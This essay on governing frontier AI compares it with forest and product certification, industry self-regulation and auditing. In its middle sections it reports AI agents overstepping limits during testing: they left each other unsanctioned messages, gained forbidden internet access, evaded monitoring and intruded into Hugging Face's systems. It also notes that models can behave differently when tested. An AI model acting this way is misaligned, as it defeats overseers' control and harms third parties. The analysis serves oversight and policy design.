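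### Rules drafted by the companies they cover

A few companies can reach agreement very quickly. FSC's members meet every three years to set policy, whereas the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits, took about a week. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the idea came from a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a state dinner. Zuckerberg sent round a draft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia gathered support, and the companies agreed to it over lunch with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is one page long and has no penalties or timetable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

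Administration officials helped shape the text, but its chief architect ran one of the companies it covers. Nobody involved had a role like that of FSC's environmental and social chambers, whose members can outvote the forest companies.

Mueller and Yoo think that good institutional design and government support can manage the risk that industry captures the process. They also expect competition to help, because firms can try rival standards and adopt the better ones. Competition works best with many adopters, and if there are only six, one large firm's practices can become the standard by default. Mueller and Yoo give the example of Nvidia's CUDA software, which was at one point almost indispensable for training advanced models, although no standards body had chosen it.

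Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose a firmer separation, in which no AI company's money would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would instead fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. This would remove one source of influence, but the rule-writers would still depend on the developers for much of what they know about the newest models. Nguyen and colleagues note that expertise has increasingly concentrated in the private sector.

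### What one hold-out can undo

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the accord's signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Both companies build AI models and rent computing power to other developers. No Chinese or European developer signed.

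The damage a hold-out does depends on the kind of danger. Suppose each of six developers has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe through an accident in its laboratory. The combined annual risk is about 5.9%. If five of them join a scheme that cuts their risk to 0.1% each, the total falls to about 1.5%. The hold-out accounts for two-thirds of the remaining risk, but the scheme has still removed three-quarters of the original risk.

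Someone who wants to misuse AI to build a biological weapon can try every model, and needs only one capable model that will help. Five well-guarded models therefore provide little protection if a sixth is just as capable and answers anyone.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish the strongest ones, which are some months behind the best American models. American customers and campaigners have little influence over these companies, and withdrawing a certificate does not recall a model people have already downloaded. A scheme limited to willing American developers could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by some months, but probably not prevent it. The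 delay would still be useful. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window" in which people can use advanced AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Hold-outs also affect the companies that do take part, and some frameworks provide for this openly. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

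The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Once one company has released a dangerous system, each further release of such a system usually adds less to the overall risk than the one before. If every developer reasoned like this, the least careful of them would set the standard for all.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original pledge to pause. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), included an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

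In the July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. Both concern models that reach its threshold for automating research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
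- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one rival is careless, though that is when such a promise is most needed. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the July text adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. An auditor could check whether a company had kept a promise to delay, but could hardly fault it for deciding not to pause when it was free to choose.

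The second promise shows how certification could be useful in a small industry. Anthropic needs strong evidence about its competitors' safety, and a trustworthy outside body could supply it. But the promise requires every relevant competitor to qualify, whereas a forest certification scheme would be a great success if it covered 90% of the world's forests. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of qualifying, all five would qualify only 59% of the time.

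Better evidence would be enough only if the companies' main problem is that they mistrust each other. If each company would hold back as long as the others did, an auditor who could vouch for all of them would solve most of the problem. But if each would prefer to race even while the others held back, the auditor's reports would only show companies which rivals were easiest to overtake, and nothing short of penalties would help.

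The companies talk as though mistrust were the problem. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and it wants common thresholds at which every developer must show that its safeguards are adequate. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would lie or how a developer would pass the check. *Pacing the Frontier*, which came from employees, similarly describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

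That pressure is not absolute, however. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It has also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In that breach, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. While rewriting its safety framework, OpenAI continued to use the old one, under which it classed its Astra model as having critical cybersecurity capabilities, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. OpenAI took on these significant burdens alone, although a pause of less than two weeks is a mild test of whether a company will give up a lead.

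### Safety agreements and competition law

Forest owners can all adopt FSC's standard without agreeing on how much timber to sell. An agreement among the leading AI developers to postpone their best products would be much closer to a cartel, and it might be illegal even if the developers meant well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

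Constantin reports that Amodei therefore wants the US government to waive competition law so that developers can coordinate. Europe has no obvious body that developers could ask for an equivalent waiver. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower bill, introduced by Senators Banks and Schiff in July 2026, that would let AI companies share information about threats. The bill would not obviously protect a joint slowdown, because agreeing to delay a product goes well beyond sharing a warning. The common measurements and incident reports that OpenAI recommends in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* should raise fewer legal difficulties, because each company would still decide for itself what to release.

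*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Whatever the companies' motives, Olson's theory is a reason for caution, because small groups organise well for any purpose, including raising prices. Six firms that meet often and watch each other closely are equally well placed to enforce a safety agreement or an agreement not to compete. An exemption would be safer if it covered only specified safety measures and if public officials could see what the companies had agreed.

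### Too few firms for a fair test

Researchers can compare thousands of certified farms, forests or factories with similar uncertified ones. With six frontier developers, even a large improvement from safety frameworks would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Suppose that three of the six submit to audits and three do not, and that after five years the audited firms have the three best safety records. A permutation test asks how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. It takes the six records as given, tries every way of labelling three of the firms "audited", and counts the labellings that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The number of labellings is

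6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

The real labelling is one of 20 possible labellings. Swapping its labels gives an equally large gap in the opposite direction. A two-sided test counts both, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/20 = 0.10, however large the effect. Researchers conventionally require 0.05 or less.

A few more firms would make a much lower p-value possible. Twelve developers can be assigned to two groups of six in 924 ways, so the p-value could be as low as 0.002. But the developers that volunteered would probably be those with the least to change, as in Mexico's Clean Industry programme. Counting each model as a separate case would also add little, since a company's models share its staff, methods and management.

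A better design would be to draw lots for the order in which developers are first audited. Careful firms could not put themselves first, and because six firms can be ordered in 720 ways, the test could in principle produce much stronger evidence. But every developer would have to accept the lottery, and firms awaiting an audit would have to carry on as before. In so small an industry, they would be more likely to copy what the auditors had recommended to their rivals, which would be good for safety but would hide the effect of the audits. If the test counted catastrophes rather than lesser incidents, all six firms would most likely have none, and the comparison would be no evidence of whether audits work.

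### A compulsory body for AI developers

A law could deal with hold-outs by making membership compulsory. Several proposals in 2026 used as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas suggested an AI version in April and describes how fast the idea spread. Google adopted the structure in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body supervised by the government. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

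Under Google's proposal, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and would later become a condition of deployment in the United States. A developer would then weigh the cost of complying against losing the American market, rather than against the small reward that buyers offer for safety. Each developer could also be more confident that its rivals were not saving money by skipping the tests.

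Thomas would extend this pressure to companies outside the body. Foreign developers would have to follow its rules without a vote on them, and American cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until the body had certified it. The makers of foreign open-weight models have no reason to cooperate, so the American firms that deployed them would have to pay for testing. A public registry of approved models would keep firms from duplicating tests. Thomas concedes that a determined user could still reach a foreign model, and expects the rules to work better for businesses than for individuals. Compulsory membership would therefore stop American developers from undercutting each other, but it would do much less to stop a terrorist from using a downloaded model.

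The question of who controls the rules would remain. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber those from industry, as they do by 12 to 10 on FINRA's board. A government supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. The supervisor would decide which companies had to join, because existing members might otherwise set the membership criteria to suit themselves. Thomas would start with any developer that has a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, but admits that this measures the scale of training, not what the model can do. A company that trains more efficiently could reach the frontier while staying below the threshold.

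FINRA's safeguards also depend on having many members. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so those on its board are a small sample of the industry. Thomas proposes elections for industry's seats, to stop any one company from pushing rules that favour it, but an election among half a dozen developers would put nearly all of them on the board. Thomas also expects members to want their rivals scrutinised, since a rule may cost one company much more than another. That could happen, but companies that meet regularly for years may equally learn to leave each other alone. This is why the design needs Thomas's supervisor, which can itself enforce the rules and punish the body for neglecting them.

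The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the risks are real but objects to concentrating so much power in one private organisation. If developers needed membership or certification to deploy models, expelling a developer or revoking its certificate could shut it out of the market and put billions of dollars and years of research at risk. American courts allow private bodies to help with regulation only if public officials keep ultimate authority. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

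Closer government supervision is the obvious remedy, but it brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Cato argues that FINRA's history shows this. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". In 1975, after the exchanges' self-policing fell short, Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve, change and enforce the rules.

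Thomas's plan addresses part of the objection. The private body would handle inspections and lighter penalties, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring, and the government supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. Developers could appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

But small numbers also create the opposite worry. FINRA can expel a broker and leave thousands of others to serve the customers. Expelling one of six frontier developers would disrupt many businesses, and perhaps parts of the government, and would hand its customers to the other five, some of whose executives might have voted on the case. Such a drastic sanction might never be used, and the developers would know it. Smaller penalties, or a ban on one model instead of the whole company, would be more believable.

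Cato would prefer several specialised private bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biology, each under an agency that already knows the field. The agency would make any decision to punish a developer, suspend a model or exclude a company, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect. Dividing the work by subject has a drawback when a single model can pose risks in every field, because the same few developers would have to satisfy several bodies and could exploit the gaps between them. Leaving exclusion to the government does not have this drawback. It is also compatible with compulsory membership, since every frontier developer would have to submit to the private body's tests but only the government could shut one out of the market.

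## Inspection at the point of sale when the danger arises earlier

Under Google's plan for a compulsory industry body, developers would submit their models for testing up to thirty days before release. Product certifiers also tend to check products shortly before they go on sale. That is early enough for a heater, but it may be too late for a frontier model, which can do harm while its developer is still training and testing it.

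### A gate before sale

The maker of a new heater finishes the design, sends samples to a laboratory and may use the certification mark only if they pass. Shops that insist on the mark won't stock the heater until then. Nearly all of the danger arises after certification. Suppose that one heater in 100,000 starts a fire each year. A manufacturer running 100 prototypes can expect one fire in a thousand years, while a million heaters in people's homes will start about ten every year.

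According to *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), many proposals for regulating AI would have developers build a system, evaluate it, and then either release it or send it back for more work. Korzekwa gives two reasons why this arrangement will not prevent the major risks of advanced AI.

Unlike a heater, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, so tests of the finished system do not reliably show how it will behave later. A simulated robot trained to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another experiment, digital organisms evolved to recognise the researcher's test environment and stopped reproducing there, so they passed a test meant to weed out fast reproducers.

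Inspection at the point of sale may also come too late. A capable system may act outside its test environment by exploiting a software flaw or manipulating staff, and its developers may not notice. Product certification prevents harm by giving influence only to systems that have passed, which fails if a system can gain influence without anyone's permission. A model in development may even be more dangerous than the released version because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, it may not yet have finished its safety training.

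Korzekwa's first reason is an objection to any test of behaviour, whether early or late. Only his second concerns when inspection should happen, and in 2023 he had to rely on examples such as phishing emails, a computer worm from 1988 and game-playing programs that exploited glitches. He also accepted that product-style rules could be useful alongside others, and he did not propose a replacement.

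In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht proposes aiming policy at the inputs to AI, meaning the companies that build the models and whoever controls the data and computing power. Leicht mostly objects that product rules would hold AI back too much. The abilities that make a model a good tutor can also make it useful to a criminal, and a regulator who considers one harm at a time cannot weigh it against the benefits. But Leicht also names two severe risks that product rules handle badly. A developer in a desperate race may release an unsafe model and accept the penalty, and product regulation "doesn't hit internal deployment", the use of a model inside the company that built it. Leicht's approach would allow some scams, crimes and lost jobs that narrower rules might have prevented.

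### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Since July 2026, the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, has been a better example of why timing matters than a worm from 1988. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills at the time of the breach.

According to OpenAI's technical report, its AI agents had gained forbidden internet access by 26 May, partly by leaving one another messages, which OpenAI had not meant them to be able to do. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its safety practices matched new laws in California and Europe.

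On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Engineers took it offline the next day, closed the holes they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not realise that the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen it in May. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agents broke out again, undetected, two days after the clean-up. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

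Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and it reported the intrusion to the police as it would any other break-in. OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models only after another internal alert, on 19 July. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. It published its full report on 26 August, three months after the first signs. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published their own analysis the same day, though OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

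Even a perfect release certificate would not have helped, because nobody would have applied for one. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) described as "never intended for public release". Only a small number of employees used it, according to a passage of the technical report that CyberScoop quotes.

The second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a product, so a certifier could have examined it, but would have examined the version that customers get. OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards for the test to measure everything the model could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a later experiment in which the instructions and software around the company's public chatbot could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. A certifier could therefore have honestly passed Sol while a far more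 dangerous version was running in the laboratory.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. In one of Anthropic's cases, the UK government's AI Security Institute was running the test, which weakens the case for solving the problem by bringing in outside testers sooner. A heater that catches fire on the test bench damages the laboratory, but a model under test can damage a third party's property, so outside testers need containment as good as the developer's.

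Inspection before sale is still useful. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or data, so the harm was modest compared with a catastrophe. A check before release is in the right place to address the danger of a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon, because the terrorist has to wait until a developer releases a model or somebody steals one.

### Certificates that inspect production

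The complaint that certification comes too late applies to certificates for finished products, such as heaters. Other certificates cover production, as when FSC auditors inspect forests whose trees may not reach a sawmill for decades. Production certificates are a better model for frontier AI than product certificates. A developer's certificate would cover its training runs, its tests and its own use of its models, whether or not it ever sold them. It would also come close to regulating the company instead of the product, as Leicht wants.

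Such a certificate might have prevented the intrusion, since many of the failures that OpenAI admits are the sort that a production inspector looks for. The company monitored many training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it had not switched those monitors on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The people who needed to know in July had not been told what one team saw in May, and OpenAI has since drawn up clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. An inspector could have found all of these weaknesses in April, before any agent had misbehaved.

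An inspector would probably not have been at OpenAI at the right time. Staff could have seen the problem for 54 days, from 26 May to 19 July. A single yearly visit on a random date had a 54 in 365 chance of falling in that period, or about 15%. Evenly spaced quarterly visits would have raised it to about 59%. FSC can rely on yearly audits because the stumps of felled trees are still there when the auditor arrives. In an AI laboratory, auditors would do better to inspect the permanent arrangements and stored records than to hope to be present when a problem occurs.

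This criticism relies partly on hindsight. An inspector needs a standard to inspect against, and what OpenAI did might well have met one written in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that companies' policies share, including an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. That is good practice, and it is why OpenAI removed the safeguards. But the industry had no agreed rule on how securely to contain a model once its safeguards were off. FSC's members could draw on generations of forestry when they wrote their standard, whereas a production standard for AI laboratories would for some years consist largely of lessons from the latest accident.

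Penalizing a developer is also difficult. A forest owner who loses a certificate can no longer sell timber under FSC's trademark, but a developer loses nothing if a model it never meant to sell loses its certificate. The certificate would have to belong to the whole company, so that misconduct in research put the label on its products at risk. Similarly, FSC's Policy for Association allows it to break off relations with a company over what it does in forests it never put forward for certification. FSC did this in 2007 with Asia Pulp & Paper, a large paper maker, over destructive forestry. But that threat works only if customers value the label, and AI developers' customers have no such label to ask for.

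### What ISO/IEC 42001 inspects

The leading developers are already certified for the way they work under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. CEPA, a policy research centre, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and IBM among the holders. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, and private auditors check that it does. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors, and in January 2026 Britain's accreditation service approved the first auditor under its scheme. Forest certification has the same layers of standard, auditor and accreditor.

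The standard covers a company's procedures. CEPA notes that the certificate does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude or that ChatGPT will always be accurate. The standard does not list dangerous capabilities or set a minimum strength for test environments. A company decides how much risk it will accept, chooses its controls, and explains why it has left out any that the standard suggests. The auditor checks that the company has done this and follows its own procedures. This is mostly a compliance review, and a company willing to accept a lot of risk can pass it.

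The company also chooses which activities to submit for certification. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations. An auditor assigned to a chatbot for business customers has no reason to ask about the computers where researchers test unreleased models.

Even if the certificate had covered OpenAI's research, a management-systems auditor looking into the alert of 27 June could have recorded a procedure that functioned as designed. The monitoring tool worked, the staff on call responded, investigated and correctly identified the source, and someone then decided to let the test continue. To see that this decision was wrong, the auditor would have needed a view on what such agents might do next, and ISO/IEC 42001 contains no guidance on that.

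A newer European standard, on quality management under the AI Act, does not fill the gap. It is for providers of what the Act calls high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, and it mainly covers how they organise and document their quality controls. Europe's standards bodies published it in July 2026. Once the European Commission recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the Act.

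### Laws for the period before release

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly than other American rules. A large developer's published framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. The developer then sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. These duties apply to production, but they are duties to disclose, and the developer does not need anyone's approval before it starts using the model.

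The European code of practice covers more of a model's life. Developers that sign it agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout, including during development, and to run lighter evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as a stage of training or an expansion of the group of users. But the AI Act, on which the code rests, applies to companies that put models on the European market. Its preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI's prototype may have escaped the rules under this exemption, unless regulators chose to treat it as an early stage of a model meant for sale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with both legal regimes in mind, commits the company to evaluating systemic risks "before deployment", a natural deadline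 for a product but one that a research prototype may never reach.

The federal government's check comes later still. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets agencies spend up to thirty days before public release examining the most advanced models for national security risks, if the developer agrees. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the White House as saying "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet for a week when President Trump signed the order.

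American drug law also gives a regulator thirty days, but much earlier in a product's development. A company must apply to the FDA before it first tests a new medicine on people, and it may begin after thirty days unless the agency objects. Trials can harm volunteers years before the medicine is ready to sell, so the law requires one review before trials and another before sale. The executive order provides only for a review before release, and developers may skip it.

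Congress is considering a bill that responds to the intrusion by name but might exempt it from reporting. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. They would also have to report events including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage and a loss of control. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The agents escaped during a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the intrusion.

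The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made this case public, so its drafters almost certainly did not have it in mind when they wrote the exception. They also had a good reason for the exception, because testers often provoke bad behaviour deliberately and a report on every instance would not help anyone in Washington. A better rule would exempt behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment and require a report once they reach somebody else's computers.

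### A gate that the company controls

Since 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has required safeguards during development for models at its Critical level, whether or not the company plans to sell them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cited the intrusion and early evidence that Astra might have reached that level as signs of growing risk. The company announced the same day that it had paused some training for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was its first pause in development over safety. Its largest planned training runs of one kind remained on hold while smaller ones continued. About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks.

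These pauses halted work on models that were not on sale, which a release certificate could not have done. But each company decided when to pause, how much work to pause and when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complained about this in an interview with Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. He wanted predictable pacing that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

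OpenAI's next pause, in late September, followed a smaller escape on 20 September, when an agent in training got a question through to a public chatbot. OpenAI had by then written a safety case for the training, in which it argued that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the incident exposed a gap in its controls. Monitoring worked better. The monitors detected the behaviour within fifteen minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, though it took about two and a half hours to stop the task. In the spring, agents had kept evading the same kind of restriction for weeks.

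Eight days after the escape, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be compulsory before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. It conceded that full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, were still a goal.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and required a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. The details appear in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In research, the model stays in a sealed environment without internet access. When employees start to use it for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the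 company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in the risk.

Product certification has nothing like the middle gate, which has already proved useful in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few employees a model built for long tasks, saw kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed, and suspended access. If the company had gone straight from testing to release, its customers would have found these failures. The episode also shows that a model can pass its review and still be unsafe, so somebody has to keep monitoring it afterwards.

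OpenAI itself decides whether a model may be released. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a safety committee oversees the decisions. The committee is part of the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and in these matters its members may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. That is a stronger check than most companies have. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that watches OpenAI's corporate structure, is still cautious, writing that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. Outside testers examine the most capable models, but only in preparation for release. By then the model may have been reading the company's messages and source code for some time.

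OpenAI's proposal for common thresholds, published at the end of November, would move the check earlier across the industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. Developers would decide when a check was due partly from the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Because developers can measure perplexity during training, the check would apply to research prototypes as well as products, and outside inspectors would have a reason to visit before a company had decided whether to sell the model.

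## What an outside auditor can see and confirm

An inspector who visits an AI laboratory at the right time still has to find out whether the developer's claims are true. Any audit involves a claim, a standard to judge it by, evidence, access to that evidence, a test, a finding and publication. Forest auditors can rely on each of these, but AI auditors often cannot.

### The steps of an audit

If a forest owner claims to leave a ten-metre strip of trees standing along every stream, the claim applies to a fixed place. But if an AI developer claims that its safeguards stop untrained people from getting serious help with a biological weapon, the claim could apply to one model, a chatbot built on it, or everything the company runs, including versions that only its staff use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of a company's best-behaved product can still give readers a false impression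 of the company.

The auditor then needs a standard. A forestry standard can specify the width of the strip, but a developer's framework typically calls for safeguards that are strong enough and leaves the company to decide what that means. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that there is also no agreed standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

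A forest auditor can inspect stumps, check maps and sales records, and talk to neighbours, and the forest's owner does not control all of these sources. An AI developer produces and keeps nearly everything its auditor would want to read. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish about new models, and found that the developers had done 68% of them themselves.

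FSC's auditors can arrive unannounced and read confidential records. At the end of 2025, most AI evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A few had more access, usually under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators often get little background information and little time. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

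The forest auditor's test is a tape measure. If the strip is nine metres wide, the owner has failed, and a second auditor would get the same result. An AI tester tries to extract forbidden help from the model. A single success disproves the developer's claim, but any number of failures leaves some doubt. If testers make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, solves

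(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Even if testers fail to get past the safeguards in 3,000 attempts, the safeguards might still let one attempt in 1,000 through. If people made 100,000 attempts a year, about 100 could succeed, or more if real attackers are more skilful than the testers.

When a forest auditor finds a failure, the Forest Stewardship Council's (FSC) rules determine how serious it is and how long the owner has to fix it. AI evaluators have no common grades or deadlines for failures, and the developer usually decides how to respond. Anyone can check in FSC's database whether a certificate is valid, whereas an AI developer can often influence what its evaluators publish and when.

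### Access, secrets and missing measurements

AI auditors see less than forest auditors partly because developers withhold access they could grant, but also because some information should stay secret and nobody can yet measure some of the relevant properties.

A willing developer could let auditors test a model with its safeguards switched off, read its reasoning, repeat the company's tests and interview staff. The interviews may matter most. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), accepts that outside assessments can add independence and expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate".

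The need for secrecy is a more legitimate reason to limit auditors' access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any safeguards, and a detailed report on a model's knowledge of pathogens might help the people it is meant to stop. Outsiders do cause leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues for protecting both sides' secrets.

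Secrecy makes an audit slower and more expensive but rarely impossible. Companies negotiating a merger already let a small separate team read sensitive files that the rest of the buyer's staff may not see. AI auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises with monitored computers. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has also worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute to try running evaluations inside sealed areas of a chip, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

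Missing measurements are a harder problem than limited access. Even if a developer opened every file, an auditor could not determine whether a model would behave badly in a situation nobody had thought to test, or how much a safeguard reduced the chance of an attack. The developer's own staff do not know either. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and that its engineers saw the results, but nobody can yet confirm that the tests were good enough. More openness would help researchers work on this problem, but until they solve it, a certificate should not imply that the tests were adequate.

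### What TÜV Rheinland missed

Product certifiers have also missed hidden conduct, even where measurement was easy. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. European law required an outside body to check the company's quality controls, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German auditor. TÜV visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and March 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

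PIP was filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in the approved design. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that he had ordered staff to hide this from TÜV, and they cleared away the evidence before its visits. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after the implants began to rupture unusually often.

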